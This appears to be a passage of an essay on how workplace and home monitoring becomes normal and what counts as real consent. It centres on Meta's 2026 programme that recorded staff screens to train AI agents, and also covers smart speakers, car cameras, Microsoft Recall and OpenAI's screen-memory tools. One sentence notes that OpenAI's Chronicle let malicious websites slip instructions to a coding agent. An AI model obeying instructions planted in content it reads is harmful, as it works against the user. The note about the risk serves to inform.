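Selinger and Rhee are less concerned with any one worker than with how a society decides what to allow. As Hartzog and colleagues restate their argument, normalization takes two forms. In "unexceptional habituation", people find surveillance too ordinary to think about. In "favorably disposed normalization", the routine experience of surveillance inclines them to see it as acceptable or even desirable. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

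1. As monitoring becomes common, it seems more normal, and people feel less uncomfortable about it.
2. Discomfort is often what moves people from disapproving of something to doing something about it.
3. People's views therefore shift for no reason, or for no good reason, and without their noticing.
4. Those views shape what voters and lawmakers permit, so a society can end up with far more surveillance without ever having judged it on its merits.

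Hartzog and colleagues imagine a school that starts with fitness trackers in gym class. It then monitors brain activity to see whether pupils are engaged, and later feeds full brain scans into software that personalises lessons. Parents might accept each step because of the one before, even though they would have rejected the scans at the start.

The first step has a real basis in psychology, but most of the evidence comes from other settings. Research on the "mere exposure effect", for example, suggests that people come to like things more simply through repeated exposure. Hartzog and colleagues accept that the evidence is incomplete, but think lawmakers should act before the long-term studies are done, because by then normalization may have gone too far. Their position depends on the judgement that acting too late would be worse than acting too early, and someone who expects large benefits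 from monitoring could reasonably judge the opposite.

There is also a good case for letting norms change. Exposure makes people comfortable with good things as well as bad ones. Many people lost their unease about working for a woman by working for one, and the role of familiarity doesn't make their new attitude suspect. Older norms have no special authority. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* points out that norms often reflect outmoded and discriminatory ideas, and criticises courts for assuming norms can be permanently settled. Treating the privacy norms of 2005 as the correct ones would repeat that mistake.

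Familiarity can change a norm without discrediting it. It counts against a norm if people would abandon it once they noticed the change and learned the facts, provided they could still go back. Comfort with women as managers would easily last under those conditions. Nobody knows whether comfort with screen recorders would, because employers seldom give people the chance to go back to working without them.

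The people who grow comfortable with monitoring may not be the people it harms. *Surveillance Normalization* (2023) argues that measures introduced against COVID-19 could accustom the public to government surveillance in general, while the police direct much of that surveillance at racial minorities. In an office, managers may be relaxed about a recorder that their call-centre staff find oppressive. A norm that most people accept can be legitimate for them, but their acceptance is not evidence that the others consent.

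### When changed acceptance counts as consent

An employer can rely on changed acceptance if it comes from people who know what the monitoring does and have a refusal that works. They needn't be free of distress, since someone can dislike a fair bargain and still keep to it. Nor is the absence of distress enough, because adaptation removes it too. The following observations would be good evidence:

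- People can say what changed their minds, and their source would have revealed harm if there had been any.
- Their answer stays the same after the employer shows them what the recorder captured last week.
- Colleagues have refused and kept the same duties, pay and prospects.
- After a month with the recorder switched off, they ask to have it back.
- Newcomers who have never worked under a recorder accept it about as often as long-serving staff, given the same facts.

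The month without the recorder is the most informative of these. It applies Elster's reversibility check, and people then decide whether to give up privacy they have, rather than whether to regain privacy they have lost. But a month may be too short to undo years of adaptation, so willingness to have the recorder back is stronger evidence from someone who has worked under one for six months than from someone who has always worked under one.

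Suppose the employer tries this with the 380 who clicked "agree". An outside body collects the answers, and the recorder returns only to the computers of those who want it. If 230 ask for it back, the employer has good evidence of consent from 57.5% of its 400 staff, instead of the 95% it first reported. Those 230 can't consent for the other 150, so the employer should leave the recorder off for all 150. Some of them may say they had forgotten about it until it was switched off, and others that they had wanted it gone all along. The employer would learn from their answers whether the original request failed to get people's attention or failed to convince them that they could say no.

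## Screen recording to train and check AI agents

The employer in that example records screens to supervise its staff, but companies can also record them to teach AI agents how people use computers or to check what the agents did. Staff may then be told that nobody is monitoring them, although the software captures much the same things as bossware.

### What an agent learns from a screen

A recorder built for training typically logs keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and takes a screenshot from time to time. Arranged in order, these records pair what was on the screen with what the person did next. Developers can train a model to predict the action from the screen. When the model runs as an agent, it processes an image of the screen, predicts what a person would do, does it, and repeats this with the updated screen.

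Developers can generate such examples artificially, but artificial data lacks people's unpredictable responses when, for example, a window moves or changes size, as Kayne McGladrey of the engineering association IEEE points out in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*.

A model can't learn much from a click near the top right of the screen unless the recording also shows that there was a "Send" button there and, ideally, what the email said. So even developers who only want an agent to press the right buttons have a reason to record what is on the screen, including anything other people have written.

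### Four uses for one recording

Suppose an insurance clerk copies a list of customers from a spreadsheet into an AI agent and asks it to email them. The agent emails one customer twice. The clerk then does nothing on her computer for 12 minutes. Her employer could use a recording of that afternoon in four ways.

| Use | What the employer looks for | What it could mean for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
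| Training an agent | The order of her clicks and keystrokes | An agent takes over part of her job |
| Security review | Customer names leaving the spreadsheet | An investigation into a data leak |
| Checking the agent | Why it sent the second email | Proof that the mistake wasn't hers |
| Judging the clerk | The 12 idle minutes | A worse rating |

She could reasonably accept some of these and refuse others. The check on the agent may protect her, so agreeing to it doesn't mean she would also let her manager count her idle minutes.

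How fully she can withdraw her consent also depends on the use. If the recording was used only to check the agent, the employer can delete it and little remains. But deleting training data doesn't change a model already trained on it, and removing one person's contribution from that model is difficult. Consent to training is therefore close to irrevocable once the training has happened, which a consent form ought to mention.

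Function creep is tempting here because the recordings already exist. A manager who wants to know about those 12 minutes only needs access to the file, and can get the answer without buying anything or asking the clerk to install anything.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

The best-documented case is a Meta programme that staff protests and a data leak halted in 2026. Meta announced it in April in a memo posted to one of its AI unit's channels. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reports that the software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of approved apps and websites on US employees' work computers. Meta told her it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for any other purpose.

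Staff immediately asked whether they could opt out. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The approved list included Gmail, and Bosworth suggested that anyone concerned might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. An employee can follow that advice, but a friend who emails her doesn't know which computer she will read the message on.

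Some employees were asked for consent. heise's *After protests* reports that some repeatedly ignored the request, while others found ways to disable the program in their device settings. Other staff later said that their teams saw no such request. Since Bosworth had ruled out refusing, clicking "agree" could only confirm that an employee had been notified. The staff petition, *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, said that executives had been able to opt out. If that is right, Meta could run the program with exceptions and had chosen who got them.

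The programme was larger than first described. Paul and Sterling, reporting for Reuters at the end of May, found that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days. One of them analysed the log files with an AI model and concluded that Meta had added the recorder to its existing data security software. She wrote that this gave the recorder access to web addresses, code changes and anything people copied and pasted, and that it stored this data unencrypted. Other employees replicated her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details.

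If she was right, this was function creep from the start, because staff had known the underlying software as a security measure. She also argued that the extra data would let Meta build an agent that could choose an option from a dropdown menu and decide what to do next, while clicks alone would only let it build one that could operate the menu.

### From protest to suspension

On 12 May, employees at several US offices left flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in meeting rooms and toilets and by vending machines. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that the flyers asked colleagues to sign the petition and cited their legal right to organise. The petition passed 1,500 signatures within weeks and later passed 1,800.

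Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a company meeting by arguing that AI models learn from watching very capable people, and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce the same data. This is a real reason to record skilled staff, but it doesn't justify denying them a choice. A better argument against choice is that volunteers may not be typical, as Taivo Pungas of the software company Pactum warns in the TechTarget article, though he calls an opt-in programme ideal. An agent trained only on people who don't mind being recorded might learn little about jobs full of confidential work, although those are also the jobs where recording does the most harm.

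Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) describes an early June memo in which Meta promised stronger privacy protection, let employees pause the recorder for 30 minutes and allowed some to request exemptions. According to heise, recording resumed automatically after each pause. An employee would have had to pause it 16 times to stay unrecorded through an eight-hour day, assuming Meta allowed that. Pausing also protects only the sensitive material that an employee expects. If a colleague's message about an illness appears on her screen, the recorder may have captured it before she can react.

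People could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive content, had bandwidth problems at home, or worked in the field with limited access to power. Simply objecting to the recorder was not among the reasons heise lists.

The same memo said that strict controls allowed only a few engineers to access the raw data. Bosworth had earlier called the programme "tightly controlled", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. On 18 June an employee found that people across the company could read the data. Outlook Business reports that Meta's first attempt to fix the problem failed. On 22 June a security notice told staff that the exposure covered 45,000 database tables, which held data such as full prompts, transcriptions, private conversations and performance data. One employee also reported seeing tax and medical records, according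 to Quartz (2026).

Bosworth blamed wrongly configured access lists and conceded that the programme had fallen short of its own privacy review. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and it paused the collection indefinitely. Business Standard reported that the programme was still suspended as of mid-September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Meta had not said how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained a model on them, so employees did not know whether their data was still being used.

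### What the case shows about habituation

Meta's employees had been monitored before. Companies routinely log work computers for security, and Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* distinguishes the new recorder from such logging mainly by its purpose. Staff who had already been logged still objected to the recorder within weeks. This is evidence against a strong version of the drift argument, which holds that people who have got used to one intrusion accept the next.

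The resistance to Meta's recorder is weaker evidence against habituation itself, because people can start noticing something familiar again when it changes. Meta gave the recorder a new name and a new purpose, and announced it in the same week that it confirmed layoffs of about 8,000 people. Employees then had further reason to notice the software because it drained batteries and used up internet allowances. A program that used less power and data, and had a more ordinary purpose, might have met less resistance.

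Only two months passed between the announcement and the suspension, so we can't tell from the protest how employees would have felt about the recorder after two years. If Meta had kept it running until 2028, the people who signed might have stopped noticing it, given up, or gone on objecting.

The signatures also don't show how many people objected. About 2.3% of the 78,865 employees Meta had before the layoffs signed (1,800 signatures), and the rest may have been content, afraid, resigned or unaware of the petition. The share of recorded employees who signed is unknown, because the programme covered only US staff and the petition wasn't limited to them.

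Other workers probably could not do what these employees did. These employees were well paid and unusually skilled, and their complaints made international news, but their jobs were not secure. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), the labour researcher Emily Mazo says that tech workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago. A Meta employee in London who was recruiting for a union told Bansal that colleagues had long considered high pay a fair exchange for the risk of a layoff, but became willing to organise when they also faced invasive monitoring and other grievances.

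The technical skill of Meta's engineers may have mattered more than their pay. They could examine the log files, disable the recorder and notice that the data was open to everyone. Most office workers have little chance of discovering a problem with a recorder, but the engineers found one within about two months.

Platformer's author began writing in 2019 about Meta's contract content moderators, whose work was closely tracked by automated systems and who could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week. People who label data for AI companies work under similar monitoring. Recording full-time engineers caused an outcry partly because it subjected them to monitoring that contractors had put up with for years, so the reaction may reflect who was newly affected more than how much monitoring people in general will accept.

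It is also unclear how much the protest contributed to the suspension. Six weeks of flyers, signatures and internal argument won short pauses and a few grounds for exemption, but Meta suspended the programme only after the exposure. The petition had warned of such a breach, and employees who were suspicious of the programme may have been more likely to look for one and report it. But Meta said it stopped because of the security investigation. If the access lists had been correct, it could have kept recording people who had plainly said they did not agree.

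### Recording at other companies

McGladrey expects other large technology companies to follow Meta if it avoids serious disruption or lawsuits, and Platformer's author also thinks Meta won't be the last. The closest cases reported so far differ from Meta's in important ways.

In January 2026, according to Roytburg, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors, through the training-data company Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs. The contractors were told to remove confidential material first. Their screens aren't recorded, and they can choose which files to send. But former colleagues may have written some of the slides, and a former employer may own them, so their consent may be needed too.

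Oracle is a less certain case. In April, more than 600 laid-off Oracle workers signed a letter asking for better severance terms. They claim the company used them to train AI systems before dismissing them. Bansal doesn't describe any screen recording at Oracle, and the company did not respond to her request for comment. Meta's programme is therefore the only well-documented example of a large employer recording its own staff's screens to train agents.

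### When logs of AI use become records of people

Recording an agent to check its conduct is easier to defend than recording a person to train an agent. If a clerk's agent writes to a customer twice, someone has to be able to find out why, and OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents relies on having the full conversation. But a complete log also shows what the human asked for, when, and how often.

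Employers already use some of this information to judge staff. Futurism reports that Meta made AI use a factor in performance reviews. In July, 26 current and former employees sued the company over the May layoffs, alleging that AI systems had helped select people and had penalised those on medical, parental or family leave. Fortune (2026) lists keystroke and activity data among the alleged inputs, along with dashboards showing how many tokens employees used. (Tokens are the chunks of text that AI models process, and companies often pay for AI by the token.)

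Counting tokens makes sense for controlling costs, but it is a poor way to evaluate employees. Suppose an employee normally uses two million tokens a month but spent four of the past six months on parental leave. Her six-month average is about 670,000 tokens a month, a third of the average for a colleague who worked at the same rate throughout. Unless someone corrected for the leave, her manager's dashboard would show low AI use. The complaint alleges that Meta made no such correction.

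Meta denies the allegations and says that people, not AI, made the decisions, according to HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. The suit also alleges that an engineer announced the Model Capability Initiative in a post few people would see, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. Recordings from that programme may not have influenced the layoffs, since Meta could have had activity data from other tools. If they did, Meta broke its promise to use them only for training. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that a judge indicated in July that he would not immediately block most of the dismissals, but would look more closely at those of four workers on visas. The employees' contracts require individual arbitration, so each has to pursue the underlying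 claim alone.

How long a log lasts and who can read it are hard to establish because one prompt can leave several copies. One copy can be in the user's own history, another in the employer's administrative records and a third with the AI vendor, which may keep it for a while to detect misuse. Each copy can have its own readers and deletion date, so an employer's promise to delete its logs after 30 days does not cover the vendor's copy. Even a correct description of who may read a log can suddenly stop being true, as Meta's employees found three weeks after the memo about a few engineers.

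### The people on the other side of the conversation

Meta's programme also recorded people whose consent the company had never sought. In a question-and-answer document for staff, Meta confirmed that the recorder would capture chats and emails between US employees who had it installed and people abroad. Meta did not install the tool in Europe, where it would have faced much stricter rules, but a German employee's words could still enter the training data through a colleague's screen in California.

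Meta told employees outside the US about this "in the interest of transparency", its spokesperson said to Paul and Sterling. This gave them notice but few options, because they could hardly stop writing to their American colleagues. Outsiders, such as job applicants or relatives who wrote to a Meta employee, were worse off because they would not have received the internal notice.

Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB doubts that this settles the matter. It is unclear whether European law would treat the capture as incidental or as monitoring. It is also unclear whether Meta could use the messages to train an AI model at all, since people wrote them to do their jobs and Sardeli considers training incompatible with that purpose.

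A correspondent who learns about such a log can try to have her data removed. The GDPR lets people request a copy of their personal data and, in many circumstances, its deletion. According to the petition, Californian law gives employees similar rights. But Meta told staff that it would "dissociate" the recordings from information identifying the employee, and so could not look up or delete any individual's data.

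Dissociating recordings from employees' names means a manager can't easily search them for one person's idle minutes, but it also prevents an employee from finding and withdrawing her own data. Someone who emails the employee may be worse off than she is, because the sender's signature is still visible in the recording of her screen. Anyone who opens the file can read who wrote the message, but the company has no index for finding it when the writer asks for its deletion.

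## Always-on assistants at home, in cars and on personal computers

Meta put its recorder on employees' work computers and told them they could not refuse. Many people choose devices that record them at home because they find the devices useful. Their consent looks much stronger than the employees', since they could have gone without. But living with a listening speaker may make a recorder at the office seem less strange to them.

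### What each product records and when it asks

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa. The microphones are always on, but the speaker processes sound on the device until it detects a wake word such as "Alexa". It then sends the user's request to the company's servers. The owner agrees to this when she sets up the speaker and connects it to her account.

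A screen-remembering program saves what its user does on a computer so that she can search it later. She agrees to this when she sets up the computer or changes a setting. A recording wearable, such as a pendant or glasses with a microphone, picks up conversations wherever its owner goes. The owner accepts the terms in a phone app, and the people she talks to may see at most a small light. A personal AI agent uses the accounts its user connects, such as email and calendar. She usually grants access before she knows which tasks she will give the agent or which messages it will read to do them.

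| Product | What it collects | When the owner agrees | Who else it picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | Requests, and speech it mistakes for the wake word | At set-up | Family and guests |
| Screen-remembering program | Images of the screen, or clicks and typing | At set-up or in the settings | People who write to the owner |
| Recording wearable | Conversations, sometimes video | In the phone app | Anyone nearby |
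| Personal AI agent | Email, files and other accounts | On connecting each account | Correspondents |
| Automated car | Location, cabin video, the car's surroundings | On buying the car or switching on a feature | Passengers and passers-by |

In each case the owner agrees once, and the recording then continues in situations she may not have pictured. Phone permissions work similarly. *Modeling End-User Affective Discomfort With Mobile App Permissions Across Physical Contexts* (Wu, Logas and colleagues) asked 44 Android users twice a day for four weeks how concerned they were, at that moment, about a randomly chosen app using a particular permission. On a scale from 1 to 5, concern was about half a point higher in a shop than at home, other things being equal. The kind of access mattered more. Concern about sound recording was 1.2 points higher than concern about the basic communication permissions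 used for comparison.

Software could in principle learn a user's habits and answer such requests for her. Wu and colleagues warn against simply copying her past decisions, because she may have made some of them uneasily or for lack of an alternative, and the software would repeat them.

### Smart speakers in 2017

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) studied how people explained their decision to have a smart speaker, or not to, when the devices were new. They asked 17 owners to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker but decided against it for reasons other than price. The recruitment material did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people with strong views on it.

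Eight of the non-users had avoided speakers because of privacy concerns, and the other nine did not think a speaker would be useful enough. The owners expressed few concerns. Fifteen had put a speaker in one of the busiest parts of the home, and none mentioned considering privacy when deciding where to put it. Their diaries contained no sign of the precautions that people took in the Helsinki study of home surveillance.

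When the researchers asked about privacy directly, 11 owners said they had traded some of it for convenience or were willing to. Five avoided thinking about it, and one had never connected the smart speaker with privacy before the interview. Two of the 11 had once taken great care to protect their data. One of them, describing the search for alternatives to the big companies' services, said "it was just too much to fight, and I just gave up". This digital resignation began before the owner had the speaker, so the speaker can't have caused it.

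The owners hardly used the privacy controls. Eleven knew about the button that switches off the microphones, but only two had used it, one of them mostly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Fifteen knew they could look through their recordings, but only one had deleted any. Four owners said that walking over to press a button defeats the purpose of a hands-free device, and nine said they would rather unplug the speaker. Several wanted something like a browser's private mode, which the speakers didn't offer. The low use of the controls therefore isn't proof that customers are content.

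Many participants also reassured themselves that no company could record everything, because storing it would take too much space. But text transcripts would take up little space. If a household speaks 30,000 words a day (an invented figure), a year of transcripts takes up about 65 megabytes, roughly the size of 15 phone photos. Companies may not keep such transcripts, but storage space is a poor reason to rule it out. Owners could also be wrong about who was listening. According to *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, people were surprised to learn in early 2019 that Amazon employees were analysing Alexa recordings.

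Two interviewees felt they had already lost some privacy elsewhere, but they drew opposite conclusions about accepting a speaker. An owner said he already gave Amazon so much information that a little more didn't matter. A non-user thought that a phone could listen in and that there was no choice about it, but saw a speaker as one more intrusion that could still be avoided.

### Drivers who compare the car with the phone

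Drivers of automated cars have made the first kind of argument more often. For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 Americans who regularly drove cars with automated driving features, 12 of them Teslas. Such cars can record location and speed, and some film the cabin to check that the driver is paying attention. Only three of the drivers had specific concerns about this. Most (13 in the paper's text, 15 in its table) compared the car with phones and online services they already used. One said he had been online since 1995, so his information was "out there somewhere".

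The drivers did not generally mention smart speakers or other devices at home. Perry and Ammari make that connection themselves when they describe the car as an extension of the "leaky home". The interviews are therefore better evidence that people cite their phones to justify monitoring in the car than that they cite devices at home.

"They already know everything" is a good reason not to worry if the new device adds little to what the same company already has. The smart-speaker owner who was unconcerned about Amazon could at least make that argument. It was weaker for one Tesla driver, who thought the car revealed more about him than Google knew and pointed out that he could stop sharing his location on the phone but not in the car. He was still unconcerned. The argument is even weaker at work. Google may know where an employee was on Saturday, but her manager doesn't, so a tracker that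 reported her location to him would give the information to someone new.

Some drivers also accepted that the car needed cameras to monitor the road, and used the same reasoning to justify a camera pointed at themselves. Both may improve safety, but a camera that detects pedestrians would work without one that watches the driver's eyes.

Drivers could not always refuse the cabin camera without losing what they had bought the car for. Tesla required the camera for Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished version of its automated driving software that it released to selected owners. One driver, a privacy researcher, was "not super happy" about the camera but accepted it to get the software.

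Perry and Ammari interpret the drivers' indifference mainly as resignation that companies have cultivated. That fits the drivers who felt they had no alternative better than it fits one who said the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far", and who might make the same trade even if he had a real alternative. The researchers concede that some participants may have made informed choices. They also spoke to each driver at only one stage, so they can't show that anyone had become more accepting.

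The same privacy researcher was the only driver to obtain her car's data log, which Tesla made available to Californians. It listed every time a door opened or closed and the car's speed second by second. She had not expected so much detail, though she struggled to say how it could harm her. The other drivers had accepted the recording without being able to see such a log.

### How objections changed Microsoft Recall

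People do not always resign themselves to monitoring, as Microsoft found in 2024. On 20 May it announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and uses AI on the computer to make the pictures searchable, so that users can find documents or web pages they only partly remember. Microsoft originally planned to turn it on by default.

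Critics soon found that the early version of Windows Recall stored its records without proper protection. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, any app on the computer could have extracted the whole database. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that the exposed material included passwords and financial information. It also reports that users, security professionals and privacy campaigners objected.

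Microsoft changed Recall's default setting before any customer had received the feature. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), the company promised that Recall would stay off unless users turned it on, that users would have to prove their identity before searching it, and that the computer would encrypt the screenshots. On 13 June, five days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed the release and offered Recall to volunteer testers first. As BetaNews noted in *Microsoft postpones Recall* (2024), the new computers went on sale without one of their main attractions. More delays followed, and users still had to opt in when Microsoft released Recall generally in 2025.

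Because Recall is off by default, someone who uses it has at least decided to turn it on. If it had been on from the start, many people would probably have left it on, much as many shoppers in the gift-card experiment kept the card they were given, and their later use would be weaker evidence that they had chosen it.

The new design also limits employers. An IT administrator can disable Recall on a work computer but cannot turn it on for an employee, and Microsoft says administrators can't view other users' pictures. An employer therefore can't use Recall to do what Meta did, but it can still encourage employees to turn it on. Microsoft promotes Recall as a way of making its own workforce more productive, and an employee whose manager recommends it may hesitate to leave it off.

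The protest is evidence against a strong version of the drift argument. After years of search histories and location tracking, many people still objected to a program that photographs the screen. But the critics included experts who had found a serious security flaw, so the protest doesn't show how many ordinary users would have minded a secure version. Usage figures wouldn't show this either, because fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in September 2026, according to The BL:UF.

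A researcher who broke the first version of Microsoft's Recall also got into the rebuilt one, using only an ordinary Windows login, and Microsoft replied that the feature was working as designed. In October 2026, Huculak reported in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* that the company was testing an app that users must install from Microsoft's store and that saves only the items they add by hand. The first reactions were still rather negative, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*. Microsoft apparently still plans to offer Recall more widely after some changes, according to a German news report from November, *Windows 11* (2026).

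### A log of clicks and typing for an AI agent

OpenAI has since released similar software for Macs, but both the person and an AI agent use its record. In April 2026 it introduced Chronicle, which gave its coding agent, Codex, a memory of what had recently been on the user's screen. Few people are likely to have turned Chronicle on by accident. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026), a user had to change two settings in the app and then grant it two permissions on the Mac.

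Users had more trouble understanding what they had agreed to. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that the company could use the resulting memories to improve its models if the user's ChatGPT settings allowed it, so what a user had agreed to depended partly on a choice she might have made long before. The Chronicle feature also made it easier for a malicious website to slip instructions to the agent, since the agent could now read whatever the site displayed.

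In August OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History. 9to5Mac reports that the new version records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, but doesn't take screenshots. The user chooses whether to turn it on and, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, which apps and websites to include. ChatGPT can then find a document she was working on yesterday or pick up a task she left unfinished.

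Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compares Computer History to a keylogger, and Meta's employees protested against a recorder that captured many of the same things. Someone could still reasonably use Computer History at home and sign a petition against a recorder at work, because at home she picks the apps, gets the benefit and can stop when she likes. In Vitak and Zimmer's survey, people's views of monitoring likewise depended on what the data was for and who received it.

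In 2024 a Microsoft program that took screenshots caused an outcry, and two years later OpenAI offered one that logs typing. If people objected less the second time, the reason could be the default rather than norm drift, because OpenAI started with the default that Microsoft had adopted only under pressure.

Turning off such a product may also become harder the longer someone uses it. A user who turns off Computer History on the first day loses nothing. After a year, she would lose what the assistant had learned from watching her work and would have to explain it again. Part of her reason for keeping it on would then be to avoid losing that memory, even if she had come to like the recording less.

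### Does acceptance at home carry over to work?

The most direct evidence linking attitudes to monitoring in private life with acceptance of it at work comes from Germany. In *Electronic monitoring at work*, Abraham, Niessen and colleagues (2019) gave 800 people short descriptions of tracking technologies and asked whether they would accept them at work. People were more likely to accept them if they had a positive attitude to monitoring in private life or viewed surveillance in general more favourably. They were also more likely to accept a technology if it made work more productive, and tended to reject it if the employer would use it to monitor health and performance.

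In an experiment of this kind, researchers vary the descriptions at random, so they can tell how much a technology's purpose matters. They can't randomly assign people's attitudes to their private lives, so that part of the result is a correlation. An attitude to monitoring is also different from owning a device.

The correlation could arise even if home devices had no influence on people's attitudes. Suppose 100 people are relaxed about being recorded and 100 are wary. Seventy of the relaxed people own a smart speaker, compared with 20 of the wary ones. Suppose also that 60% of the relaxed people and 20% of the wary ones would accept a recorder at work, whether or not they own a speaker. Then 46 of the 90 owners would accept the recorder (51%), compared with 34 of the 110 non-owners (31%), a gap of 20 percentage points that the speakers did not cause.

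The influence could also run from work to home. Someone whose employer has logged her computer activity for years may see little harm in a smart speaker at home. Alternatively, people may be trying to sound consistent when one survey asks about both home and work.

To find out whether home devices make people more accepting of monitoring at work, researchers could recruit people who don't own a smart speaker but would like one. They would give a randomly chosen half a speaker immediately and the rest one a year later. They would ask everyone about monitoring at work before handing out any speakers, then again after three months and after a year. At the end they could also offer a few days' paid work with an optional screen recorder, since people don't always do what they say they would. If the speakers had an effect, the first group would have become more accepting than the second by the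 end of the year.

With a little under 400 people in each group, such a trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 50%. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more people. The results wouldn't apply to people who would never take a speaker, and the trial couldn't measure the effect phones have already had, because there is almost nobody without one to serve as a comparison.

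Companies sometimes create a rough version of this experiment when they release a product in one region before another. Computer History's release doesn't provide a useful comparison because, according to Notebookcheck, it reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland on 20 August 2026, only a week after its announcement.

### Family, guests and passers-by

Even if the owner's consent to a home device is sound, it covers only her. In the study by Lau and colleagues, 11 of the 15 owners who had set up their own speaker shared their home with other people who used it. The other two participants lived with speakers that their husbands or partners had set up. Neither knew about the button that turns off the microphones, and one didn't know she could look through the recordings.

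The person who sets up a device can also use it to monitor other people who use it. One owner checked what house-sitters had asked the speaker and admitted that this was "a little voyeuristic". Another liked to replay his children's questions and wanted to keep the recordings forever. Owners may not think of this as surveillance. Yet the Future of Privacy Forum's *Award-Winning Paper*, which summarises a later study of smart-speaker users, reports that participants considered recordings of children particularly sensitive and seemed more protective of other people's privacy than of their own.

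Drawing on interviews with experts on Nordic smart homes and on earlier research, Ehrenberg, Harviainen and Suominen (2023) argue in *Towards Panopticons of Convenience* that one partner in a couple, usually a man, tends to choose the technology and be the only one who fully controls it. The other lives with sensors she may not understand. Her position resembles an employee's more than a customer's, because someone else chose the system and can see what it records, and she can't easily leave. If she stops remarking on the sensors, her silence is no better evidence of consent than an employee's silence about bossware.

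Guests can ask the host to unplug the speaker, though many would feel awkward about it. *Owning and Sharing* (Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea, 2021) treats visitors' privacy as partly a matter of social rules, which people can negotiate. Strangers don't have that chance to negotiate. If the wearer of a recording pendant talks to ten people in a day, the pendant records 11 people, and only the wearer has agreed to it.

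Tesla's Sentry Mode stores images of anyone who comes close to a parked car, in case someone damages it. Of the 16 drivers whom Perry and Ammari interviewed, only the privacy researcher raised this, and she doubted that pedestrians realised they were being recorded. People who don't know about a camera can't object to it, so there may be very few complaints even on a street full of such cars. A court that asks how much privacy people reasonably expect on that street could mistake the lack of complaints for acceptance.

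## Safeguards that hold when acceptance rises

People may not complain about monitoring because they don't know about it, have got used to it, or see no point in objecting. An employer, regulator or AI company that waits for complaints will therefore often act too late. The safeguards below can work without complaints, though each has drawbacks.

| Safeguard | Whom it protects | Main cost | How it can fail |
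|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on a practice | Everyone, including people who would agree | Blocks uses that some workers want | Narrow definitions, or repeal |
| Limits on purpose and retention | People whose recordings might later serve another use | Employers and staff lose records they may need | Vague purposes and forgotten copies |
| Collective agreement | Workers who can't safely refuse alone | Time and negotiating skill | Weak representatives, or a majority that overrides a minority |
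| Consent that expires | People who have forgotten or changed their minds | Gaps in the record | Automatic clicking |
| Review against a written baseline | Staff whose monitoring grows in small steps | Paying an outside reviewer | A dependent reviewer, or a baseline that was already too high |

Bans and data limits also protect clients and colleagues who appear on someone else's screen, while the other three safeguards mainly protect the people the employer asks for consent.

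### A ban that consent can't lift

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employee's consent is not an exception, so the ban still applies if she has grown used to the software.

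In the EU, the ban would cover software like the program that flagged a customer support worker for anger she says she didn't feel. The program that counted an English teacher's smiles is a harder case, because the Act's introductory notes exclude detecting a smile or a frown unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. European Commission guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that judges a worker's mood from the wording of her emails, and it probably wouldn't cover a headset that only listens for "please" and "thank you".

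Under the Commission's guidelines, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, and an employer can't use it to track stress or burnout in general. Tiredness doesn't count as an emotion under the Act, so an employer needs no exception for a system that detects a lorry driver falling asleep.

The ban does not cover an ordinary screen recorder like the one on the 400 employees' computers. The Act classes some other AI systems for monitoring workers as high-risk, which adds obligations but does not prohibit them. No public study appears to have measured how many employers stopped using emotion recognition because of Article 5, so the case for the ban rests more on its design than on results.

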